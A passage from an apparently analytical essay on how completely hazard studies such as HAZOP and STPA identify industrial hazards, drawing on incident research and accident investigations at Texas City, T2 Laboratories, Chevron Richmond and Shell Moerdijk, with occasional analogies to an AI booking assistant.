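|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Hazards of one distillation unit | About 200 hazards from their own analyses | The HAZOP identified it | 35% |
| Suokas and Pyy | Contributors to incidents | 51 incidents at seven plants, plus 18 from a data bank | Judges decided that a method would have identified it | 55% |
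| *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* | Safeguards | Plant drawings | The worksheet listed it | About 12% to 83% |
| Mukharror and colleagues | Scenarios for one separator | 54 scenarios agreed by three experts | The worksheet stated both cause and consequence | 24% to 35% |

A researcher can honestly report very different results for the same team, depending on the rule for giving credit. Suppose an accident has one physical, one human and one management contributor, and a team finds each independently at the Finnish rates. If credit requires finding all three, the team's chance of earning it is 0.66 × 0.49 × 0.33, or about 11%. If finding at least one is enough, the chance is 1 − (0.34 × 0.51 × 0.67), or about 88%.

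Either rule can be right. If all three contributors were necessary for the accident, removing any one would have prevented it, so finding one may be enough. But a team that finds only the physical contributor might fit an alarm that later stops working because nobody maintains it, which could be the management failure the team missed.

Comparisons within a single study are safer than comparisons between studies, because the incidents, judges and scoring rule stay the same. The gap between 55% and 29% therefore doesn't show that Finnish analysts in the 1980s were nearly twice as thorough as Indonesian analysts today.

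### From physics to people

The fall from 0.66 to 0.49 to 0.33 is a comparison of this kind, and it is the most useful result in the Finnish work. Other evidence supports it. Pasman and Rogers say that people recognised early that HAZOP represents human error and organisational failure poorly. The Danish HAZOP did badly on operating mistakes. Taylor adds that HAZOP finds only some latent failures, faults that go unnoticed until somebody triggers them, often by doing the right thing. For example, an operator correctly fills a reactor that a leaking steam valve has already made too hot. HAZOP tends to find such faults when they concern the process itself and lie within the node under study.

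A plausible reason for the pattern is that conservation of matter and energy limits what can happen in a vessel, but no comparable equation limits what an operator may believe about a tank or what one shift may forget to tell the next. Whatever enters a vessel must either leave or accumulate. Taylor and colleagues argue that HAZOP's starting points are complete for any plant model built from mass and energy balances and the properties of the substances. Engineers using such a model can still forget a substance's property or a low point in a pipe.

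Human errors are easiest to list where there is a written procedure to depart from. Action error analysis raised the Danish total from 35% to 99% by listing human errors, but it worked from a finite set of prompts, 15 written steps and ten kinds of error, and interlocks had already made many errors impossible. The Finnish study also included action error analysis, yet human contributors scored only 0.49. Maintenance errors and misdiagnosis were among the contributors that were hardest to identify. The Danish team excluded repair and maintenance from its analysis, and an operator who misdiagnoses a fault may carry out every step of the wrong procedure correctly.

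Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, argue that only an approach covering plant, people and procedures together can be complete. They may be right, but there is little evidence of what any such approach achieves. *Evaluation of the quality of safety and risk analysis* (1988) reported little scientific evaluation of hazard methods. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, still found no empirical basis for preferring one way of managing safety over another.

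The conference assistant's hazards concern how it interprets the user's meaning, whether it has misread a booking, and what it tells other people. They don't involve pressures or temperatures, so they resemble the contributors that scored 0.49 and 0.33 more than those that scored 0.66. The resemblance is loose, because developers can record an agent's actions and run the same task again, whereas nobody can rerun a night shift. A log of actions would suit the prompts of action error analysis well, but it would help less if the assistant misunderstood the request and booked the wrong trip while carrying out each step correctly.

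## Texas City, T2 Laboratories and Chevron Richmond

The Finnish judges had to estimate what a hazard study would have found. After a serious chemical accident in the United States, federal investigators can sometimes read the study the plant actually did. Their reports on three accidents show how a major hazard can remain in an industry that has used HAZOP for decades.

A hazard study can fail to prevent an accident in at least four ways. The hazard may be outside the study's scope. The analysts may not know about it. Other people, perhaps in the same company, may know about it but not tell the analysts. Or the team may identify the hazard and nobody acts. Anyone judging HAZOP has to separate these cases, because a recommendation that managers ignored is not evidence that the team missed a hazard.

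### An overfilled tower at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting an isomerisation unit, which rearranges hydrocarbon molecules. They fed liquid into a distillation tower for several hours while none flowed out of the bottom. The tower overfilled and its relief valves opened. Liquid ran into a blowdown drum, which collects emergency releases and vents them to the air, and poured out of the drum's stack. The liquid formed a flammable cloud, which an idling vehicle probably ignited. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

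None of the instruments for detecting a high liquid level in the tower worked that day. Technicians had not calibrated the level transmitter for the liquid's actual density, so it showed a level below 100% and falling while the tower overfilled. Worn parts jammed the high-level alarm, and the sight glass was too dirty to see through.

The refinery had done a HAZOP of the unit in 1993 and revised it in 1998 and 2003. The 1993 team evidently thought of overfilling, since it listed the level instruments as a safeguard against it. But none of the three teams traced the liquid through the relief valves, into the drum and out of the stack, or checked whether the drum could hold it. Those who separately reviewed the relief system concluded that overfilling was not credible because the transmitter and alarm would prevent it. Nobody then classed those instruments as critical, and investigators found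 no record of work on the transmitter in the five years before the explosion.

*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses the term "probative blindness" for safety work that provides assurance without justifying it. The relief review looks like a clear case, and was arguably worse than no review because it gave people a reason to stop worrying about the tower.

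*Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP* (Wu and Lind, 2017) lists Texas City among the sites whose studies did not consider start-up or shutdown. This was a serious gap, because in steady running liquid leaves a tower about as fast as it enters, so hours of filling with no outflow would be an obvious departure. The limited scope doesn't explain why the study teams also failed to identify a blocked outlet as a cause of high pressure. An outlet can block in normal running, and all eight teams in the separator experiment found this cause.

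The missing scenario had already happened at the refinery. In February 1994, another tower in the same unit overfilled while its level reading stayed at 91%, and its relief valves released a large amount of vapour through the same blowdown system. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board documented eight serious incidents involving the blowdown drum between 1994 and 2004, of which the refinery had investigated only three. The 1998 team did not address the two from February 1994, and the 2003 team did not address one from 1999. In July 1994, a distillation tower at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales also overfilled, causing an explosion. The British regulator then recommended a device that automatically shuts off the feed, but the Texas City tower did not have one.

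The HAZOP teams made one recommendation that might have helped, which was to check that the unit's relief valves were the right size. They first asked for this in 1993. An engineer closed the item the next year, relying on a contractor's study that had left out the pipework from this tower. The 2003 team asked again for a review, with a target date of 31 March 2005, eight days after the explosion.

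All 15 people who died were in or around trailers that BP had placed near the unit as temporary offices. A team had assessed one of these trailers with a checklist, which correctly led the team to require an analysis of the trailer's location. But nobody on the team was trained to do that analysis, so they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead. BP placed nine more trailers there without any assessment.

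BP had not written down a maximum level for the tower, although this constraint is easy to write. Its documented limits for the tower covered only pressure, and gave a maximum of 70 psi when the correct figure was 40. BP also had software that recorded when a unit ran outside its limits, but without a limit for level, it did not record earlier start-ups in which the level had gone beyond the transmitter's range. Later HAZOP teams therefore lacked that evidence too.

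A written limit might still have failed that day, because a program would have checked it against a transmitter that showed the level falling. The conference assistant could have the same problem if its spending cap relies on a card balance that the bank updates overnight. It could then exceed the cap many times in an afternoon without the program detecting a violation.

### An unknown reaction at T2 Laboratories

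T2 Laboratories, a 12-person company in Jacksonville, Florida, made a petrol additive in a single reactor of about 9,300 litres. On 19 December 2007, during the 175th batch, the cooling failed. The reactor burst ten minutes after the operator sent for the owners. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) puts the explosion at the equivalent of 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed four people, including one of the owners, and injured 32, most of them at neighbouring businesses.

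T2 knew that the first step of its process, which combined molten sodium with another ingredient, gave off heat. Tests after the accident showed that above about 199°C the sodium also reacted with the solvent, far more violently. Pressure in the test cells then rose at about 32,000 psi per minute and burst them. Before building the plant, the owner who was a chemist had run about 110 batches in a one-litre reactor. By his account the temperature never passed 193°C, which was about six degrees too low to reveal the second reaction.

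T2 probably never did a HAZOP. One of its design consultants had said it needed one, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no evidence of one. The fire destroyed some of the company's records, so a study could conceivably have existed. However, T2 had sized its emergency vent for the gas expected in normal operation, and there was no sign that anyone had considered a runaway reaction, which is hard to reconcile with a competent study. The federal rule on process safety did not require T2 to do a HAZOP, because the mixture fell outside the rule's definition of a flammable liquid.

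The Board thinks a comprehensive HAZOP would probably have revealed the need for proper tests. This is plausible because "no cooling" is a standard HAZOP deviation, and a team that considered it would have had to ask how hot the reactor could get. Nobody at T2 could have answered that question. A HAZOP can therefore expose a gap in the team's knowledge even if it can't fill it.

But T2's staff already had good reasons to ask. Three of the first ten batches had heated up unexpectedly, and T2 adjusted the recipe and carried on. It later made the batches a third larger with no recorded analysis of the risk. A HAZOP team of the same people might easily have written "temperature rises, operator increases cooling" and moved on to the next deviation.

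The second reaction was largely unknown, because investigators who searched the literature found nothing published on the reactive hazards of making this additive. Runaway reactions in general were well known. The Board had counted 167 serious accidents with reactive chemicals in the United States between 1980 and 2001. Runaway reactions still happen with materials that seem harmless. Insurance Journal's *Kentucky Food-Color Plant Was ‘Catastrophe Waiting to Happen,’ CSB Says* (2026) describes one in a sugar-based caramel colouring at a Louisville plant, after a vent pipe failed.

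T2 could have avoided the explosion without discovering the second reaction. Its reactor had a rupture disk, a thin plate that bursts to release pressure, set at 400 psi. If it had been set at 75 psi, the disk would probably have opened during the first reaction and let the contents boil off before they reached the dangerous temperature. Like the separator's relief valve, it would have worked regardless of why the cooling failed.

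### A thinning pipe at Chevron Richmond

On 6 August 2012, a pipe carrying hot oil ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. Vapour from the oil engulfed 19 employees and ignited about two minutes later. All survived, including a firefighter who was inside a burning fire engine. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Fire* (2013) reports that about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment in the following weeks.

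The pipe failed because of sulfidation corrosion, in which sulphur compounds in hot crude oil react with iron and gradually thin the steel. Refiners first observed it in the late 1800s, and it occurs at every refinery that processes crude oil. Near the rupture, the pipe had lost 90% of its thickness since 1976 and was down to about 0.8 millimetres.

Chevron had a hazard study of the unit, but according to Wu and Lind, it did not identify sulfidation as a way for the pipe to fail. It listed only general safeguards, such as inspection and a corrosion allowance, which is extra metal added to a pipe to make up for expected losses. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Refinery Fire* records a later recommendation that the county require hazard studies to document why each safeguard is expected to work. Under that requirement, a team that listed inspection would have had to find out which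 pipes the inspectors measured, how often, and what they found.

Claims Journal's *U.S. Board Tells Chevron to Check Refineries for Damage* (2013) reports that Richmond refinery officials saw signs of pipe thinning over the ten years before the fire. In 2001 Chevron had installed stainless steel, which resists sulfidation much better, in the same section of a nearly identical unit at El Segundo, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB draft report says neglect led to Chevron Richmond refinery fire*. ISHN's *CSB* (2013) quotes the Board's chairman as saying that the company had also overlooked internal recommendations to replace the Richmond pipe with a safer alloy.

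Corrosion like this is hard for HAZOP to find because the method looks for departures from the design intent, and a pipe can thin for decades while flow, pressure and temperature stay within their normal ranges. The one departure at Richmond was that the refinery had begun to process crude oils with more sulphur. The team would have caught it with the guide word "more" if they had treated sulphur content as a variable. Chevron's omission was not unusual, since all eight teams in the separator experiment also missed corrosion.

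### Which failures count against HAZOP

| Failure | Texas City | T2 Laboratories | Chevron Richmond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the scope | Start-up | The whole process, if T2 did no study | None evident |
| Unknown to the analysts | None evident | The sodium–solvent reaction | None evident |
| Known elsewhere but not brought in | Earlier overfilled towers | Runaway reactions in general | Sulfidation, and the stainless steel at El Segundo |
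| Identified but not acted on | Relief-valve checks and trailer location | The consultant's advice to do a HAZOP | Advice to replace the pipe |

Texas City has a long record of failing to act on hazard findings, though this is weak evidence about whether HAZOP finds hazards. In 2001, auditors found that 9% of the refinery's recommendations from hazard studies were still open, some of them since 1993. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) argues more broadly that audits there identified serious risks but did not lead anyone to intervene.

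Whoever commissions the study is mainly responsible for its scope. Some teams apply guide words to the steps of a start-up procedure, but the standard method is to work through a drawing pipe by pipe, and there is nothing on the drawing to prompt the team to consider start-up and shutdown.

Any list that people make by discussion is limited by what they know, so it would be unfair to blame HAZOP for missing a reaction that no chemist had reported. T2's case suggests that experiments are the remedy. For an AI agent, the equivalent is to run it in a test environment under conditions harsher than expected. T2's chemist did not test his small reactor under such conditions.

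The strongest evidence against HAZOP is that relevant knowledge existed but never reached the team. The method has no step for searching accident records or asking a sister plant what it has changed, so it relies on someone in the room remembering. Federal rules are meant to compensate by requiring hazard studies to address earlier incidents with catastrophic potential, but *PHAs* (Miller and Lakhani, 2025) still lists poor documentation of earlier incidents among ten common failings. It finds that teams routinely discuss such incidents and then leave them out of the record. The Danish engineers' short session with an accident checklist was a partial remedy.

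These judgements are made in hindsight, when the right question is easy to see. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, suggest judging analysts by what studies at similar facilities had anticipated. Chevron and Texas City both do badly by this standard, since Chevron's own engineers had dealt with the problem at El Segundo, and the same thing had happened before in the same unit at Texas City. T2's owners deserve more sympathy over the chemistry, but not over their response to the early batches.

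### How common each failure is

Kaszniak (2010), in *Oversights and omissions in process hazard analyses*, reviewed the Board's investigations for flaws in hazard studies. According to MacGregor's *Results Matter*, the review covered 21 major incidents between 1998 and 2008, with 39 deaths and 282 injuries, and the most frequent flaw was a failure to identify credible causes. The 2009 conference version blames "continued misapplication" of the techniques, while MacGregor, who promotes a rival method, blames HAZOP itself. The count alone can't show which explanation is right, because a missed cause looks the same in the worksheet whether the method or the team was at fault.

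Wu and Lind give a finer breakdown, taken from a 2014 analysis by Qadir. Qadir drew a fault tree for the HAZOP process itself, where the unwanted event was in effect "the study misses a hazard", and found 17 sources of omission. Seven accidents serve as examples. The table below groups the sources by the four failures, with two extra rows for those that don't fit.

| Failure | Sources of omission | Accidents cited, of 7 |
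|---|---|---|
| Outside the scope | Excluded from the scope of work; too little time or budget; start-up and shutdown ignored; external events ignored | 2 |
| Unknown to the analysts | Limited expertise or industry knowledge | 2 |
| Known elsewhere but not brought in | Incident history ignored; outdated drawings; wrong operating limits; missing safety information | 5 |
| Identified but not acted on | Credit for a safeguard that nobody maintained | 2 |
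| Mistakes in the study | Unsuitable method; credit for a safeguard that was not independent; error in analysis; human factors ignored; guide word left out; key variable left out | 5 |
| Limits of the method | Inherent limitation | 0 |

Ignored incident history has the most examples of any source, with four: Texas City, Chevron and two fatal accidents at plastics plants. This fits the reading of the three accidents above, but the examples only illustrate the list, and nobody counted how often each source occurs across all hazard studies. The table's last row, for HAZOP's inherent limits, is empty because no example was given for it, which doesn't show that HAZOP has no such limits. T2 is listed under limited expertise, although there is no evidence that T2 did a HAZOP at all.

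The fault tree covers only the study, so it has almost no place for recommendations that managers ignore. The closest entry is credit for a safeguard that nobody maintained. A review that used only these 17 sources would therefore understate the failure to act on recommendations.

Primatech's *Causes of Process Safety Incidents* summarises an analysis of 68 of the Board's investigations. The leading problems involved abnormal or non-routine work, safeguards, plant siting, and procedures, followed by a group that included previous incidents. Accidents involved five such problems on average and as many as 13, so an accident can rarely be attributed to a single failure.

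The separator researchers took the claim that incomplete scenarios contributed to 52.5% of incidents from a 2017 dissertation. The figure can't come from either sample, because 11 of 21 incidents would be 52.4% and 36 of 68 would be 52.9%. The smallest sample that gives 52.5% is 40, with 21 incidents affected. Kaszniak's review covers 21 incidents, so the figure could be the share of about 40 investigations that found any flaw in a hazard study, but this is a guess. The 52.5% is best left out of any argument about how complete HAZOP is.

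### The practitioners' defence

Process Improvement Institute, the consultancy that reported the 80% overlap between paired teams, replies to these criticisms that a HAZOP done properly finds most scenarios, and nearly all of the major ones, before they happen. The team must include leaks from corrosion and similar damage among its deviations, and must separately study start-up, shutdown and maintenance during operation. It also needs a competent leader, experts from the unit, accurate drawings and procedures, and a good understanding of the technology. Under these conditions, the consultancy says, any accident that does occur is already in the HAZOP report. When its own studies have missed scenarios, it was usually because the client declined to include the non-routine phases.

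The consultancy has an interest in selling longer studies, but it has led thousands of HAZOPs, so its account of what clients leave out deserves some weight.

Texas City partly supports the defence. The explosion happened during a start-up that the HAZOPs apparently had not covered, and a team that went through the procedure step by step would very likely have asked what happens if the outlet stays closed. It is less clear that the team would have acted on the answer. The relief reviewers had already considered overfilling and dismissed it because of the instruments. Miller and Lakhani describe how teams reject severe scenarios because several independent failures would have to coincide. At Texas City the transmitter, the alarm and the sight glass did all fail together, which was not so unlikely given that the refinery was maintaining none of them properly.

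T2 probably had no study, so its case can't test the claim, but it does show how much the claim depends on its last condition, "a good understanding of the technology". The consultancy accepts that ignorance of chemical reactions has caused spectacular accidents, but blames this ignorance on poor management of safety information. That may be true of a large company with a laboratory. But when a reaction is missing from the published literature, meeting the condition means already knowing much of what the study was supposed to find out.

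At Chevron, a study of start-up and shutdown would have made little difference, because the pipe thinned and burst during normal operation. The relevant requirement is to consider damage such as corrosion, and a team that took it seriously would probably have identified sulfidation. The consultancy's view that neglecting non-routine phases matters far more than any other weakness therefore fits one of the three accidents.

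The defence is hard to refute because it has so many conditions. When a HAZOP misses something, someone can nearly always find an outdated drawing or a missing expert afterwards. A fair test would grade each study against the conditions as it finishes, then check whether the high-graded studies miss fewer scenarios. The consultancy's own audits suggest that more than 80% of HAZOPs fail at least one condition, so even if the defence is right, it doesn't cover most of them.

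### The hazards that never caused an accident

Accident reports have the same bias as the Finnish incident sample because they mostly leave out hazards that engineers had already dealt with. The Clyde platform's deeper liquid seal, for example, will never appear in an accident report.

The bias can be very large. Suppose a plant has 100 hazards, each of which causes an accident on average once a century if untreated and once in 10,000 years if treated. A study that finds 90 of them leaves 10 untreated. The plant can expect 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 accidents a year from the hazards the study missed and 90 × 0.0001 = 0.009 from those it found. About 92% of the expected accidents come from missed hazards, even though the study found 90% of the hazards.

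If the study had found only 50 hazards, the share would be 99%. Someone who read only the accident reports could barely distinguish the two studies, yet the plant with the weaker study would have more than four times as many accidents. To distinguish them, a researcher would need accident rates for comparable plants with better and worse studies. Kaszniak's sample contains only accidents, and about 60% of the 68 incidents in the larger sample involved processes not covered by the federal rule that requires a hazard study.

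MacGregor recognised part of this problem and asked whether the hazard studies done before major accidents were unusually bad. He compared HAZOPs that had satisfied the owners of ordinary oil and gas facilities with the results of his preferred method. In that method, the analyst follows the flow through the drawings before the meeting and writes down how each component could fail. At a heavy-oil facility, the HAZOP listed 58 distinct causes and his method listed 93. At a gas well, the HAZOP listed 67 and his method listed 119.

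These counts don't show how many causes the methods had in common, and a longer list may contain more trivial entries. The heavy-oil HAZOP also found five causes that MacGregor's method could not have taken from the drawings, such as special maintenance concerns that only the facility's staff would know about. But the same HAZOP listed nothing under loss of power, loss of instrument air or an external pool of burning liquid, even though the facility handled flammable and toxic gas under pressure.

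## The Shell Moerdijk explosion and the STPA method

On 3 June 2014, operators at Shell's chemical works in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, were warming two reactors with ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid that Shell believed could not react with the catalyst inside them. At 22:48 one reactor exploded. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015), debris landed up to about 800 metres away, and two contractors suffered bruises and second-degree burns. NL Times' *Shell fined €2.5 million for Moerdijk explosion* (2019) reports that a Dutch court found Shell had not taken enough precautions.

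Shell had a good reputation for safety. Unlike T2, it had studied the hazards of its plant several times. Its safety devices also worked as designed, unlike the level instruments at Texas City. Nancy Leveson, the MIT safety researcher, uses the accident to argue that engineers look for too narrow a range of causes. Her alternative to HAZOP is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which analysts use to identify how control actions, including correctly executed ones, can lead to a hazard.

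### The start-up

The reactors belonged to a unit that uses hydrogen to make an intermediate for styrene, a raw material for plastics. In each reactor, liquid trickles down over a bed of catalyst pellets. Shell replaces the pellets every three or four years because they lose their effect. Before production can resume, operators send ethylbenzene and nitrogen through the reactors to wet and warm the new pellets. Separator vessels then split the liquid from the gas, which flows through a valve to a flare, where it burns.

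The pellets get properly wet only if enough liquid and gas flow in the right proportions. The designers had calculated that this needed 475 kg of nitrogen an hour, but on 3 June the flow was about 240 kg. Heating began at 20:56. The flow of ethylbenzene to the second reactor then became unsteady, falling almost to zero twice in the last hour, and some of the pellets stayed dry.

At around 90°C, ethylbenzene that had soaked into the pellets began to react with oxygen from barium chromate in the catalyst. Flowing liquid carried the heat away from the wet pellets but not from the dry ones. The dry patches grew hotter until, at about 180°C, the ethylbenzene also reacted with copper oxide and gave off gas. The reactors had too few temperature sensors to detect these hot spots.

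At 22:16 the liquid in the second separator rose above 87% of the measured range, and an automatic safeguard closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare. The level soon fell again, but the outlet had to be reopened by hand. The panel operator had done this earlier in the evening but did not do it this time, and the pressure rose slowly to 7.8 bar by 22:45. An alarm for 12 bar sounded at 22:48:03, and the second reactor burst 23 seconds later.

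Engineers had set up the control software for normal production, with no automatic control loops for the warm-up, so the operator adjusted heat, flows and levels himself. He and his team leader knew the unit well in production, but neither had started it up after a catalyst change. Alarms went off throughout the shift, but the two men did not worry about them because levels had also been unsteady in earlier start-ups. When the temperature rose too slowly, the operator added heat. The first reactor went from 20°C to 130°C in two hours, or 55°C an hour. The design specified 30°C an hour, but nobody had put that figure in the work instructions, and the crew had agreed on 50°C an hour. One lesson the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) drew from the accident is that control systems must keep a process stable during start-up as well as in steady running.

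### A belief from 1977

In a 1977 laboratory test, Shell heated ethylbenzene with the catalyst of the time to 130°C, found no reaction, and from then on treated ethylbenzene as inert towards the catalyst under all conditions. The test could not have revealed the reaction, which starts at 180°C, much as the T2 chemist's small batches had stopped about six degrees short. The test also applied only to a reactor full of liquid, where no catalyst pellet can dry out.

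The conditions then changed. Shell adopted the trickling design for its later plants. It approved a new catalyst after tests in 1999 and 2000 that did not involve ethylbenzene. In 2011 the manufacturer altered its production process, and the catalyst's content of hexavalent chromium compounds, which are strong oxidisers, rose from 0.1–0.2% to as much as 5%. The safety data sheet showed the change, but the manufacturer did not point it out because the product still met the specification it had agreed with Shell.

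Shell assessed the risks of the plant or its catalyst on at least four occasions:

| Study | How it treated the warm-up or the reaction |
|---|---|
| Desk Safety Review, 1997 | Covered production and the later treatment of the catalyst with hydrogen, but left out the warm-up as harmless |
| Safety report, from 2000 | Described ten accident scenarios for the plant, none of them a reactor explosion |
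| Reactive Hazard Assessment, 2010–2011 | Treated ethylbenzene as flammable, and never asked whether it could react with the catalyst |
| Risk screening of the altered catalyst, 2014 | Assumed that it behaved like the old one |

The third study is the most surprising, because its purpose was to find dangerous reactions. Shell had adapted the method from one for judging the environmental effects of substances. It did not consider conditions inside a reactor and could not handle a material as complex as a catalyst, so the team relied on assumptions. The data sheet for ethylbenzene included a warning about violent reactions with strong oxidisers. Testing the reaction could have shown that ethylbenzene was not inert. But according to KIVI, the Dutch engineers' society, a Shell safety engineer later explained that the company's programme of runaway experiments had also skipped this reaction because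 the liquid was supposedly inert.

Shell also had two warnings from its own plants. In 1997 and 1998 it had told the inspectors reviewing the Moerdijk design that a runaway was impossible. A month after the first start-up in 1999, operators caused one during a restart by adding too much hydrogen too fast. Shell fitted extra temperature protection but did not revise its position. In 2010, a reactor at a sister plant in Nanhai, China, went above 685°C during the same warm-up step. The operators suspected ethylbenzene, but Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak and did not look into the operators' explanation. The investigators may have been right, since the Nanhai reactor held the catalyst in its earlier, low-chromium form, but a laboratory test would have settled the question four years before the Moerdijk explosion.

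### What a HAZOP would have started from

Shell had HAZOP available but chose a Desk Safety Review for this unit, so the accident doesn't directly show what a HAZOP misses, though it does show what information any team would have had. Suppose a HAZOP team had taken the warm-up as a node, with the design intent "circulate ethylbenzene, an inert liquid, with 475 kg of nitrogen an hour, and heat at 30°C an hour". Using the guide words, the team would have found every deviation in the table below, all of which occurred on 3 June. The middle column is a guess at what a competent team would have written.

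| Deviation | Likely consequence if the liquid is inert | Consequence on 3 June |
|---|---|---|
| Less nitrogen flow | Uneven wetting, poorer catalyst performance | Dry patches that could not shed heat |
| No ethylbenzene flow | Slower warming | More dry patches |
| More heating | Damaged pellets | The reactions started and sped up |
| No gas outflow | Pressure rises until nitrogen stops flowing in | Gas from the reactions had no way out |

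This team would list every deviation and still miss the explosion, because it would fill in the consequence column based on the word "inert" in the design intent. By contrast, most of the separator teams did not write down the deviation at all.

An error in the normal range is even harder to catch. After the accident, Shell calculated that proper wetting needed about 1,700 kg of nitrogen an hour. A crew that supplied exactly 475 kg an hour would have had less than a third of the gas it needed, but no deviation to record. Guide words only prompt a team to consider departures from the intent, so they don't help when the intent itself is unsafe. A good team leader might still have used "other than" to ask what else ethylbenzene could do in the reactor besides warm the pellets, but somebody would have had to doubt a belief that was then twenty years old.

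### Failures and control

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson argues that traditional methods treat an accident as a chain of failures, so engineers try to make each component reliable and put barriers between failures. She instead treats safety as a control problem. In her view, an accident happens when nothing keeps the system within safe limits, and a broken part is only one possible reason.

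Leveson's main example is software, which does not wear out like a valve and usually causes harm by doing what its developers intended in a situation they did not foresee or had misunderstood. People can cause harm in the same way by following a procedure. At Moerdijk, the level protection closed the gas outlet as its designers had specified, which trapped the gas. In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, she finds that no physical control failed until the reactor and separator burst.

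The Nanhai incident supports her argument more than she says. The Dutch investigators list the breakdown of the central pump, which cut off the supply of ethylbenzene, among the reasons the reactor survived. Operators had also circulated liquid for six hours before heating, and they reopened the gas outlet in time. Still, the Nanhai reactor survived with a broken pump, while the one at Moerdijk exploded with its equipment working. A study that looked only for broken equipment would have judged Nanhai the more dangerous of the two.

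The criticism applies better to fault trees, and to methods that start from failed components, than to HAZOP. Leveson grants that HAZOP looks at deviations as well as failures. "No gas outflow" is a deviation whether a valve breaks or a program closes it. All eight separator teams found the blocked outlet, and a team with the Moerdijk drawings could have listed the level protection as another cause. But no HAZOP guide word prompts the team to consider each automatic action in turn and ask when it would be dangerous even if the system worked as designed. Analysts do this in one stage of STPA.

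### STPA in four stages

Analysts first list the *losses* that the people responsible for the system want to avoid, such as deaths, damage or lost production. They then list the hazards that could lead to those losses. Leveson, too, treats a hazard as a state of the system, and her Moerdijk analysis lists only two hazards: the exposure of people to toxic chemicals, and an explosion or fire.

Next they draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what. Each controller sends control actions down to the thing it controls and receives feedback from it. Each also has a *process model*, its picture of that thing's current state. For software this may be a few stored variables, and for a person it is a set of beliefs. At Moerdijk the operators and the control software sit just above the reactors. Plant managers, Shell's design organisation and the Dutch regulators sit higher up,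 and Leveson includes them because they too act on process models that can be wrong.

In the third stage, analysts ask how each control action could be unsafe. There are four possibilities: the controller does not give the action, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. The table applies these possibilities to one of the operator's actions, opening the gas outlet to the flare.

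| Type | Unsafe control action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The operator leaves the outlet closed while the reactor is heating | Gas collects and the pressure rises |
| Wrongly given | The operator opens the outlet while the separator is too full | Liquid reaches the flare |
| Wrong time or order | The operator opens the outlet only after a runaway has begun | Gas forms faster than it can escape |
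| Wrong duration | The operator closes the outlet again while gas is still forming | The pressure starts to rise again |

The last stage is to find *loss scenarios*, the reasons why each unsafe control action might happen. For the first row, the operator may believe the outlet is already open because he reopened it earlier in the evening. He may miss the message among dozens of alarms. He may know the outlet is closed but see no hurry, since only nitrogen is going in. Or he may give the command but the valve sticks, a kind of failure the older methods would also find. The Dutch report says the closure went unnoticed, which suggests one of the first two scenarios.

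### Turning a hazard into a constraint

Analysts get a constraint from an unsafe control action by inverting it. "The operator leaves the outlet closed while the reactor is heating" becomes

1. if the reactor is heating, the outlet must be open.

The second row of the table gives

2. if the separator is too full, the outlet must be closed.

Each rule is sensible alone, but the operator can't obey both if the separator is too full while the reactor is heating. The two rules therefore imply a third, that the reactor must not heat while the separator is too full. Moerdijk's software enforced only the second rule. In her analysis, Leveson asks whether Shell's designers had ever noticed the conflict between keeping liquid out of the flare and letting gas into it.

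These rules do well on expressibility because a program can check all three using readings from the heater, the valve and the level gauge. On 3 June, enforcing the third rule would have cut the heat at 22:16, 32 minutes before the explosion. We can't know whether that would have saved the reactor, since the hot spots may already have been generating enough heat to sustain themselves. Written as a cost function, the first rule might add one point for each minute of heating with the outlet closed.

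However, inverting a vague hazard produces a vague constraint. Leveson inverts "exposure of public or workers to toxic chemicals" into a rule that the public and workers must not be exposed to harmful chemicals. This is a reasonable aim for a plant manager, but no program can check it until somebody chooses the chemicals, the limits and the places to measure. Checking her constraint that a plant must prevent runaway reactions also requires instruments, and the sensors at Moerdijk could not detect the hot spots where the runaway began.

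### Experiments that compare STPA with other methods

Leveson says there are very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP. The one she considers best, by Jamal and colleagues in 2022, examined a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertiliser plant. A qualified HAZOP team studied the system before the plant began operating and produced 436 actions. There was later a hydrogen fire, and the HAZOP had missed one of its causes: the seal gas supply needed to shut off whenever a particular reactor tripped.

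A second team, which knew nothing about the fire, then applied STPA using only information from before the start of operation. Both teams included experts with over ten years' experience of their method. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time, and knew the plant less well. Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves. According to Leveson, only the STPA team identified the causes of the fire and the corrective actions that followed it. The STPA team also found unsafe logic in the automation, missing feedback and conflicting commands, which the HAZOP team had not adequately considered.

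This is a good result for STPA, because the analysts found a real flaw without a hint, but it is a poor measure of completeness. Leveson gives no total for STPA, and the 436 HAZOP actions are not a count of scenarios. She describes the overlap between the two lists only by kind, so a reader can't tell how large it was. A longer list is also more likely to contain any given cause, and nobody can judge how much that contributed to the success without knowing the length of STPA's list.

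The test also favoured STPA because its only incident was one that the HAZOP had already missed, so STPA could not do worse than the HAZOP. A fairer test would use several incidents chosen without regard to which method had missed them, including some that an earlier STPA had failed to predict.

Teikari (2014) describes several older comparisons in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, a review from VTT, the Finnish institute that ran the incident tests of the 1980s. Three of these comparisons appear below with the fertiliser study. FMEA stands for failure mode and effects analysis.

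| System | Compared with | Result for STPA | Analysts or source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser plant | HAZOP | Anticipated a fire that the HAZOP had missed | Jamal and colleagues; the author list appears to include John Thomas, co-author of the STPA handbook |
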